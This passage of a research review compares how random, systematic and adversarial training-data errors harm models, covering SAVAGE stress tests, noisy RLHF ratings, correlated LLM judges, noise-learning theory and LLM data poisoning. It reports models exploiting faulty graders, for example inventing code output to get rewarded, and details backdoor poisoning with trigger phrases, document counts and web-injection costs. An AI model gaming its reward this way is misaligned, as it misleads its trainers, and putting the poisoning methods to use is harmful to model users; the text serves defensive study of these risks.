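Data-cleaning software is supposed to repair such errors before training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested methods ranging from filling gaps with a column's average to automated systems that choose their own repairs. When SAVAGE deleted fewer than 10% of the values in one column, the AUC of a logistic regression, a simple classifier, fell by more than 0.05 with most of the methods. With 30% deleted, it usually fell by more than 0.15. An exception was a dataset on police stops, which had fewer highly predictive features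 for the errors to target.

Filling gaps with the median always did worse than filling them with the mean, although the median is normally more robust. In a yes-or-no column the median is either 0 or 1, so deleting enough of the more common answer flips the median and fills every gap with the other answer. The mean can shift by at most the share of values deleted.

Wrong labels and missing rows did more harm than missing values. On data about which employees resign, corrupting 25% of the rows in either way pushed AUC below 0.45, whichever cleaning method was used. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the models ranked employees in the wrong order slightly more often than in the right one.

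Fairness methods, which adjust the data or the training so that a model treats groups more equally, failed in a different way. The test used census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. It measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies. On clean data, an ordinary logistic regression had an F1 of 0.555, and every fairness method scored at least 0.471. SAVAGE then corrupted up to 10% of the rows with errors chosen to increase unfairness.

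| Method | F1, wrong labels | Gap, wrong labels | F1, missing rows | Gap, missing rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler | 0.20 | 0.06 | not tested | not tested |
| Fair Shift | not tested | not tested | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, left the model less fair than no treatment did. Learning Fair Representations nearly closed the gap, but only because its model identified almost no high earners in any group. Fair Sampler, designed for wrong labels, reduced the gap, but its F1 of 0.20 is too low for practical use. Fair Shift performed best. It was designed for changes in the relationship between group and label, which is roughly what missing rows cause.

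Prediction intervals are a useful test because they come with a guarantee. Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single number, and guarantees that the range will contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases. It sets the width of the range by checking how far the model's predictions miss on known cases, so the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the known ones. On data about the severity of diabetes in 442 patients, with 95% coverage guaranteed, the standard version's ranges contained 96.2% of true values when the training data were clean. After SAVAGE deleted about 23% of the values in one column, they contained 91.7%.

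A version designed for missing values did no better, and its coverage fell from 95% to 89%. It assumes that, once the other fields are known, gaps do not depend on the value to be predicted, but SAVAGE's gaps did depend on it. When the target coverage was 80%, the two versions covered 70.8% and 73.5%.

### Hand-made errors and searched errors

A direct comparison shows how much a test can miss when people specify the errors by hand. The designers of an earlier benchmark, Shades-of-Null, chose its patterns of missing values based on the features' importance and correlations. Zhu, Xu and colleagues ran SAVAGE on one of the Shades-of-Null datasets, which records whether 905 people in India have type 2 diabetes. A model trained on the clean data had an F1 of 0.95.

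With a budget of 10%, the hand-made gaps lowered F1 to 0.88 and the searched ones lowered it to 0.81. At 30%, F1 was 0.87 with the hand-made gaps but 0.36 with the searched ones. None of the benchmark's five hand-made patterns lowered F1 below 0.86.

The pattern found by search deleted values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it, and at most two pregnancies, so it removed information about the patients whose illness was hardest to guess from their background. The hand-made patterns never used the diagnosis to decide which values to delete. Zhu, Xu and colleagues consider it realistic for missing values to depend on the diagnosis, and their "low-risk" flag example shows how something similar could arise. If doctors order fewer tests for patients without the usual risk factors, the ones who are ill anyway will have the least complete records.

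### Is the worst case realistic?

SAVAGE looks for the worst error within limits that the user considers realistic. Zhu, Xu and colleagues therefore argue that "adversarial" here does not mean rare or extreme, in response to the objection that the worst error may be nothing like the errors in an ordinary database. A hospital could specify which fields might influence whether a value is missing, cap the share of affected rows, and rule out impossible combinations. SAVAGE reports error patterns as readable conditions, such as "at most two pregnancies", so a doctor can reject an implausible one and run the search again.

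This is a good answer for someone who wants to know how badly a system could fail, because if even the worst plausible error does little harm, milder ones need not be a concern. However, the limits are optional, and in most of the experiments SAVAGE itself chose which column to damage. The results therefore show what could happen, but not how likely it is.

The paper's own counts suggest that most structured errors are fairly harmless. On the employee data, Zhu, Xu and colleagues tried all 5,619 possible dependency graphs and tuned each to do the most damage. Of these, 4,885 (87%) lowered AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. On the census income data, with most cleaning methods, the worst of 100 randomly drawn graphs left AUC between 0.73 and 0.81, while the full search lowered it to between 0.32 and 0.67.

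The counts also help explain why ordinary tests miss the danger, since even 100 randomly chosen structured errors probably won't include one of the bad ones. The counts don't measure how often the bad ones occur in practice, because real faults are not drawn evenly from a list of graphs. The most harmful errors tended to depend on the label, and a process like lending can easily produce that dependence, though no one yet knows whether it usually does.

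### Structured errors that nobody searched for

*QuAIL* gives some idea of what structured errors do when nobody chooses them to cause harm. Its experiments corrupted about 10% of the cells in 50 datasets and left all labels correct. In the random version, numbers received small errors drawn from a bell curve, categories changed at random, and some cells went blank. In the structured version, larger values received larger errors, extreme values went blank more often, and each category usually changed to one particular wrong category. An error in one column could also spread to other columns in the same row.

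For an ordinary neural network, average F1 on the classification tasks was 78.8 out of 100 with clean data, 76.0 with random corruption and 74.9 with structured corruption. On the regression tasks, average R² (the percentage of the variation that the model explains) was 68.5, 59.7 and 56.6. Structured errors lowered both averages by about a third more than random errors did. One dataset on bike rentals skews the regression averages, because its R² fell from 93 to below 30 with either kind of corruption. Without it, random errors lowered average R² by about 4 points and structured errors by about 7.

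The comparison is not entirely fair, because the structured errors were also larger. The structured numerical errors had a typical size about 1.8 times that of the random ones, even before they grew with the feature's value. However, they were as likely to be positive as negative, so the test did not cover the constant one-sided error of a miscalibrated sensor.

QuAIL is a training method that uses a reliability score for each column. It multiplies every feature by an adjustable weight and penalizes changes to the weights of unreliable features so that the model doesn't fit their errors. This raised average F1 to 76.7 with random corruption and 76.5 with structured corruption, almost eliminating the difference between them. The benefit was largest on small datasets. However, the experimenters knew how much of each column they had corrupted, and a factory would have to find that out. Another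 method, which gave cleaner rows more influence early in training, did slightly worse than ordinary training with both kinds of corruption, possibly because the faults belonged to columns and not to rows.

### Human ratings of language models

Developers often train chatbots on human judgments. People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are noisy.

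If those errors were independent coin flips, enough extra data would make them harmless. By the square law for random labels, a noise rate of 39% would multiply the number of examples needed by about 20. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* argues that the error rate depends on the particular prompt and answers. With an average rate of 39%, some kinds of prompts could easily have more wrong labels than right ones.

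*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that rating errors lean in one direction. It examines how consistently people rate similar material. Individual ratings can look like pure noise. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor harm ratings of 100 and 0.

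Among 100 annotators, the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Screening annotators in advance would be difficult because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

Carelessness alone might produce part of this pattern. A harm scale ends at 100, so random mistakes about a very harmful prompt can only lower its rating. It's also possible that the less consistent annotators are simply more permissive, in which case removing them would discard a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

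*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, on theoretical grounds and without measurements, that reward models are likely to learn systematic errors. If raters who work under the same conditions all shift their judgments the same way on certain prompts, they will favor answers with particular wording, and the reward model will learn to reward that wording.

Systematic errors don't always do more harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in the training ratings barely changed reward models, while random labels made them worse. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 0.80 with 25% random labels, 0.76 with 50%, and close to chance with 100%. A likely reason the shift had little effect is that it affected all ratings alike, so it didn't change which answer was rated higher. A systematic error has to favor some answers over others to mislead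 a reward model.

### Automatic graders with shared or predictable faults

Language models also grade other models' answers, and developers sometimes combine several graders, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this with nine models on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

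The standard formula for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with the measured correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. As k grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

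A grader's fault can do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained can learn to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues tested both random errors and systematic faults in a grader on the same task, adding and subtracting decimals. The random errors mostly just delayed learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training for a small Qwen model and a larger OLMo model.

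| Fault in the grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

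The two trigger words had different effects because the models answered differently when they used them. Answers with "Certainly" mostly contained normal, correct arithmetic, so rewarding the word removed the incentive to improve without teaching anything harmful. With "python" as the trigger, the models wrote imitation code and made up its output, so rewarding the word also rewarded invented answers.

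Egashira and colleagues confirmed this explanation with 51 other trigger phrases. For each phrase, they measured whether answers containing it were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse, and ones that went with better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers mostly did no harm, because the model stopped using them before it could learn to exploit them.

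A grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much it will harm training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that a grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true answer. The grader made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse. The error rate also changes during training. With the full range, it rose, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer.

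Some systematic faults, though, do less harm than random ones. Rejecting half of the right answers at random lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, while consistently rejecting a common format lowered it by only 0.5, because the model learned to use another format. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic. The "python" fault also did no harm to a version of Qwen that already followed instructions and never used the word during training.

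These were artificial faults in a simple task, but some real graders fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers containing a phrase that sounded like the start of careful reasoning. After training against this judge, the model produced nothing but "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In a milder case they report, some incorrect programs passed incomplete software tests. The model's training score rose, but its performance on new problems stayed the same, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

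From such cases, Gupta and Joshi conclude that a systematic error is most dangerous when the model can find and repeat whatever triggers it, and that other systematic errors behave much like noise. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and in one comparison Qwen models learned to exploit a faulty grader but a Llama model of similar size did not.

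## The case for treating deliberate corruption of training data as the worst case

A systematic fault does serious harm only if it happens to affect the wrong records, and most of the structured errors in the SAVAGE experiments did little damage. Someone who corrupts data on purpose can look for the few errors that do serious harm. A defender therefore has to consider how much harm the most capable adversary could do, rather than rely on how errors typically behave.

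Leslie Valiant formalized this question in 1985, a year after publishing his model of learning. In his version, each example has a probability η of being exposed to an adversary, who may replace it with anything, including a record of a machine that doesn't exist. Theorists call this malicious noise. Kearns and Li assumed that the adversary is all-seeing, although they also had accidents in mind, such as hardware that rarely fails but corrupts data unpredictably when it does.

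### Two truths that produce the same data

A learning algorithm can tolerate only a strictly limited amount of malicious noise. Diochnos gives a version of the proof that needs only two kinds of example. Suppose 95% of the factory's machines are of a common type that never fails, and 5% are of a rare type. Either all the rare machines fail or none of them do, and the algorithm has to find out which. Its target is an error below ε = 5%. A model that is wrong about the rare type has an error of exactly 5%, so it misses the target.

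Whenever chance allows a replacement, the adversary inserts a record of a rare machine with the wrong label. The training data then contain:

- common machines, correctly labeled, in a share (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- rare machines, correctly labeled, in a share (1 − η)ε
- rare machines, wrongly labeled, in a share η

The right and wrong labels for rare machines are equally frequent when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives

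η = ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.05, this is 4.76%. In 10,000 records, the adversary replaces about 476, and about 476 of the remaining 9,524 are honest records of rare machines. Half of the rare machines' labels are then "failed" and half are "did not fail", whichever label is correct. The algorithm can only guess, and even a million records would be split the same way. An adversary with a higher noise rate can leave the surplus records unchanged, so the target is out of reach at every higher rate.

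Random label flips are far easier to overcome than malicious noise. By Angluin and Laird's formula, an algorithm that chooses among 1,000 rules can get its error below 5% with about 212,000 examples, even if 40% of the labels are flipped. With malicious noise at a rate of 4.76%, no number of examples is enough to get the error below 5%.

The adversary in this proof uses few of its powers. It needs to know only which machines are in dispute and what the right answer is. It doesn't need much computing power or access to the algorithm's internal state.

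The adversary in the proof does need control over whole records. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change only labels, and only on examples selected by chance. Given enough data, this adversary is no harder to overcome than random flipping. At a rate of 4.76%, chance would select only about 24 of the 500 rare machines in 10,000 records, and the rest would keep their correct labels. The adversary in the proof does more harm by overwriting records of common machines with false records of rare ones.

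The limit also helps the defender, because the damage is roughly proportional to the noise rate. Solving the formula for ε gives an error of η/(1 − η), and an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data can get close to it. With 1% malicious noise, the error would be about 1%. Valiant had concluded that learning might be feasible "only with very low error rates". Kearns and Li were somewhat more hopeful, and argued that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if their number is kept small.

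### Models that answer with probabilities

The proof assumes that the model must give a definite answer. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a model can halve its worst-case error by answering with probabilities instead.

The factory example shows why. If the labels for rare machines are evenly split, a model that always answers "will fail" gets all of them wrong in one of the two possible worlds, an error of 5%. A model that randomly answers "will fail" half the time gets half of them wrong in either world, an error of 2.5%.

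In general, the best achievable error falls from η/(1 − η) to half of that. For a target error of 5%, the tolerable noise rate rises from 4.76% to about 9.1%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm could do better than half, but with a reasonable number of examples their method only reduced the error to six sevenths of the old value, while Blanc's algorithm reduces it to half.

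Blanc also points out that the classic limit depends on a "heavy" example, which is identical each time and makes up a noticeable share of the data. If the rare machines all differ slightly, a model with definite answers can do as well as a random one by answering "will fail" for an arbitrary half of them. If the same machine does make up 5% of the data, the factory could inspect it. The classic limit is therefore about twice as strict as necessary in many realistic cases. But the achievable error is still proportional to η, and more data doesn't reduce it.

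### Adversaries who choose which records to corrupt

A malicious adversary can corrupt only records that are selected at random. In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced a "nasty" adversary that sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which records to corrupt, up to a share of about η.

Being able to choose which examples to corrupt makes the adversary about twice as effective against models that give definite answers. A nasty adversary can split the rare machines' labels evenly by relabeling half of those machines, which takes 2.5% of the data instead of 4.76%. The technician's mislabeled machines reversed a decision at the same 2.5% threshold. The table shows the lowest error that an algorithm can guarantee with unlimited data, according to Blanc, with values for η = 2% in brackets.

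| Adversary | Definite answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) (2.04%) | ½ · η/(1 − η) (1.02%) |
| Nasty | 2η (4%) | 1.5η (3%) |
| Nasty, if the algorithm knows how often each input occurs | 2η (4%) | η (2%) |
| Nasty, but able to change only labels | 2η (4%) | η (2%) |

These figures don't account for computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that how much noise a fast algorithm can tolerate depends on the information it is given in advance.

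If an algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. Whenever a fast algorithm can learn a class of rules under malicious noise at some rate, another fast algorithm can learn it under nasty noise at the same rate. The error rises slightly. Blanc puts the new error at about τ(1 − η) + η, where τ is the original error and η is the noise rate, and no general conversion can do better. At a noise rate of 2%, an error of 5% would become 6.9%.

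If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, such as 1,000, there is a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

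Contradictions in the data help explain the gap. Suppose the same machine appears twice, once labeled "failed" and once "did not fail". One of the records must be false, so the pair is some evidence of what the adversary did. A nasty adversary can avoid leaving this evidence by overwriting the honest record, which a malicious adversary can't choose to do.

Many algorithms ignore contradictory pairs of records, because the two records cancel out in their calculations. For these algorithms, Blanc and colleagues proved that the gap between nasty and malicious adversaries is at most a factor of two, even when the distribution is known. A nasty adversary replaces a good record with a bad one in one step, and a malicious adversary can get the same effect in two, by adding a contradictory record to cancel the good one and then adding the bad one.

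The unlimited gap is mostly of theoretical interest, since the rules in the proof are artificial and few developers know the exact distribution of their data. The equivalence is more useful because it means a defense designed against malicious noise is a reasonable starting point against an attacker who also chooses the records.

### Adversaries who see the data first

The proof of equivalence relies on an earlier result about secrecy. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2024) proved that adversaries who see the data before corrupting it have nearly the same power as adversaries who must commit to a plan beforehand, if the algorithm they attack can collect more data.

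The defense is to collect a much larger sample than the algorithm needs and run the algorithm on a random subset of it. An adversary who tailored the corruption to particular records can't know which records will be chosen, and so mostly loses the advantage of having seen the data.

The guarantee requires a larger sample, whose size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm has to estimate how many different values a population contains, when all the values are equally common and there are at most a million of them. If the adversary deletes records without seeing them, a sample on the order of a thousand is enough, because the number of repeats indicates how many values the population contains. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the few repeats, and the algorithm then needs close to a million records.

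The result also means that keeping a training set secret gives little protection in principle. An attacker who doesn't know exactly what is in the data can do nearly as much harm as one who does, if both can corrupt the same share of it.

### What attackers want

Some attackers may want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage by training language models with different shares of randomly corrupted text. The models' prediction error on clean text, measured as perplexity, rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. If the training objective changed smoothly with the share of poison, the exponent would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers,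 but under any such power law a tiny share of poison does almost no general damage.

Other attackers want particular errors. A supplier who wants its worn machines to pass inspection doesn't care how the model treats anyone else's machines, and would prefer it to work well enough that nobody investigates. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained language models on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from passages favoring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models tended to favor the same company in comparisons that were not in the training data.

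An attacker can also plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually don't reveal the backdoor.

The ε/(1 + ε) limit gives no protection against backdoors, because it concerns average error on ordinary inputs. If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary inputs, a model can meet any target for average error and still do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears. Malicious noise at a rate of one in a million can raise average error by only about one in a million, but it could be enough to plant a backdoor.

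### Why poison depends on the target model

The effect of poisoned data depends on what a model learns from it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear model, whose features are fixed in advance, with a simple neural model that can learn a new feature during training. Both were trained on data in which a small share of examples carried a trigger and a false label, to test how conspicuous the trigger had to be for the attack to work.

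The linear model responds to the trigger only through a small shift in the average of the data. If the attacker has 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger (the square root of 100). The neural model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, so the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root of 100). Accuracy on clean data barely changes in either case. In experiments on three standard image datasets, neural networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers at every share of poisoned examples.

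The formulas come from a highly simplified model with one artificial neuron. But the comparison suggests that the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to backdoor, and that a security test on a linear model could understate a neural network's vulnerability.

An attacker who doesn't know the target model has to rely on poison that works across models. Poison that exploits the exact decision boundary of one model may fail on a model with a different boundary. It is more likely to carry over if it teaches an association that any model would learn from the same data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned data produced with an OpenAI model changed how three of Google's Gemma models treated many public figures, although the strength of the effect was unpredictable.

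### The 250-document study

The largest study of poisoning attacks on language models so far, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for all the model sizes tested. Researchers had long measured these attacks by the percentage of training data under the attacker's control. By that measure, an attack that requires 0.1% of the data would need more documents for a larger model, because larger models train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of text grew in proportion to the model, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned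 documents.

The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of 50 as noticeable. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with an increase of more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

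Several further tests support the conclusion that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller model sizes made little difference. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues used a trigger to make an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor there made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely protected it.

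### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

The proof about rare machines suggests a reason for these results. To create doubt about the rare machines, the adversary has to match the number of honest records of them. This takes about 476 false records in a dataset of 10,000 and about 47,600 in a dataset of a million, because the number of honest records grows with the dataset. But if the false records all have a serial number in a format that no real machine uses, no honest record contradicts them, however large the dataset becomes. The adversary needs only enough false records for the model to learn the pattern.

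The same is true of a trigger phrase that never occurs in normal text. More clean text makes the poison a smaller share of the data but adds no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behavior.

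If an adversary corrupts 250 readings and a check limits the size of each error, the corruption's effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the number of honest readings grows. Collecting more data therefore works against a fixed number of bad readings, but not against a fixed number of examples that train a model on inputs it would otherwise never see.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training text would be about 155,000 documents of the size used in the study, about 600 times as many as the 250 that were enough. Larger datasets may even favor the attacker, because they draw on more sources that someone could tamper with, while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

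Later tests mostly confirm that the count matters, but the number differs between them. *TARE* (2026) repeated the experiment with different software on a 410-million-parameter model and found that adding documents beyond 250 made the backdoor no stronger. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools 161 times. No attempt to create a backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, but success became common at around 1,000.

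More complicated behavior may need much more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a software agent take a harmful action. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of test prompts. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a result about one simple behavior. Clean text does contradict poison meant to damage a model generally, so the percentage of poisoned data matters for that kind of attack.

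### How far real attackers fall short

Real attackers are much weaker than Valiant's adversary. Most have never seen the training set, don't know the algorithm, and can't edit a company's data directly, so worst-case limits may overstate the harm they can do.

An attacker's ignorance protects a model only weakly. The adversary in the proof of the ε/(1 + ε) limit needs to know very little, and Blanc and Valiant's result implies that an attacker loses little by not seeing the data. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents worked on models of very different sizes without any adjustment.

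Limited access is a better defense, because it reduces the number of poisoned records that reach the model. Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, which an outsider can't do. Graf and colleagues simulated what would happen to text that an outsider posted as comments on other people's web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments inserted in such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%.

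At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They also found that online advertising would not work, because the text of the ads doesn't appear in what the crawlers collect. Some datasets may be easier to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60.

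Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which may remove poison that has entered the dataset. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document study, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived because they read like normal text. Rewriting is therefore less effective against an attacker who wants to spread an opinion than against one who wants to plant a crude trigger.

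Training on clean data afterwards can also weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor fade slowly as training continued, but they did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived several stages of clean training and worked better in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. A backdoor may last longer because ordinary training examples never include the trigger and so never correct the response to it, whereas a general preference between two companies can shift whenever the model learns to answer questions more neutrally.

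## Which kind does most damage when the same share of training data is corrupted

Two studies compared all three kinds of noise with the same share of the training data corrupted. In the Picket experiments, random noise did about as much damage as systematic noise, and sometimes more. In the SAVAGE experiments, systematic errors did more damage than two established poisoning attacks. Neither study found the order suggested by the arguments so far, in which random noise does the least damage, systematic noise does more, and adversarial noise does the most.

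### The Picket experiments

Liu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training records and tested the resulting models on clean data. They applied random and systematic noise at three strengths, which altered 20%, 30% or 50% of the feature values in each affected record. Even the highest strength therefore changed only 10% of all feature values. In numerical columns, random errors had a typical size of 1, 3 or 5 standard deviations, and systematic errors had a fixed size of 1, 3 or 5 standard deviations. The labels stayed correct.

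For poisoning, they used the back-gradient method. It traces the steps of training backwards to calculate how changing a poisoned record would affect the trained model's errors, then adjusts the record to increase those errors. The method needs numerical data, so they tested it on only two datasets. In Wine, the task is to predict from 11 chemical measurements whether a wine is better than average. In HTRU2, the task is to recognize pulsars.

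The table shows the percentage accuracy of logistic regression, averaged over five runs. Adult is the census income dataset, and Marketing uses 13 survey answers to predict whether a household has a low income.

| Noise in 20% of training records | Wine | Adult | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 82.4 | 76.7 |
| Random, low | 74.4 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Random, medium | 72.8 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
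| Random, high | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Systematic, low | 74.1 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
| Systematic, medium | 73.2 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Systematic, high | 71.0 | 80.1 | 76.6 |
| Poisoning | 68.5 (75.5 without it) | not tested | not tested |

On Wine, medium random noise lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, medium systematic noise by 1.4 and poisoning by about 7. High random noise lowered it by 6 points, leaving the model with almost the same accuracy as poisoning did. Large enough random errors can therefore do about as much damage as a targeted attack. On HTRU2, poisoning lowered accuracy from about 94% to 88%, which doubled the error rate.

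On Marketing, neither random nor systematic noise made a noticeable difference at any strength. All of its features are categorical, which probably helps, because a wrong survey answer can't be five standard deviations from the truth, as a wrong measurement can. Liu and colleagues also tested a dataset called Food, in which about 30% of the 3,000 records contain real errors that people identified by hand. Logistic regression scored 3 points lower when trained on the uncorrected records, but a neural network and a support vector machine (another standard classifier) scored practically the same.

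The type of model mattered on Wine too. A neural network lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy to high random noise and none to high systematic noise. The network may tolerate noise better because it can respond differently to extreme values, whereas logistic regression gives each feature a single weight. Differences of less than a point mean little here, because the network's accuracy on clean data varied between 79.4% and 80.5% across sets of runs.

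### Why Picket's systematic noise acted like random noise

Picket's systematic errors in numerical columns had a fixed size but affected randomly chosen values. They therefore resemble random noise much more than a miscalibrated sensor's errors do.

If a share q of the values in a column have a fixed error b, the errors across the whole column have a mean of qb and a variance of q(1 − q)b². Random errors with standard deviation b in the same share of values have a mean of zero and a variance of qb². At high strength, q is 0.1 and b is 5, so the variance is 2.25 for fixed errors and 2.5 for random errors.

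As shown earlier, noise in a feature shrinks the slope that a simple linear model learns. The true values here have a variance of 1, so the model learns 31% of the true slope with systematic noise (1/(1 + 2.25)) and 29% with random noise (1/(1 + 2.5)). The other difference is that systematic noise shifts the column's average by 0.5, so the model misjudges clean records by a constant amount. Logistic regression with 11 related features is more complicated, but the calculation shows why the two kinds did similar damage. For random noise, the same calculation gives 65% of the true slope at medium strength and 96% at low strength, which fits the small losses at those strengths.

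Picket's errors were also independent of the label. A good wine was as likely to get a false measurement as a bad one, so the noise weakened real associations between features and labels but created no false ones. The same was true of the fixed substitutions in categorical columns, which depended only on two feature values.

### The SAVAGE experiments

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* compared SAVAGE, which searches for the most harmful structured errors, with random corruption and two poisoning attacks. The test used the Adult census data, on which Picket's random and systematic noise had almost identical effects, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the different result.

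Zhu, Xu and colleagues let each method change only feature values in the training set. BoostClean, an automated cleaning system, then tried to repair the data before training. The two attacks were the back-gradient method used in Picket's experiments and Gradient Cancelling, which starts from a bad model the attacker wants and edits the data until further training would leave that model unchanged. SAVAGE deleted values from one column. The result for random corruption is the most harmful of 100 attempts.

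The table gives the AUC of the trained models.

| Method | Logistic regression, 10% of rows | 30% | 50% | Neural network, 10% of rows | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Back-gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gradient Cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

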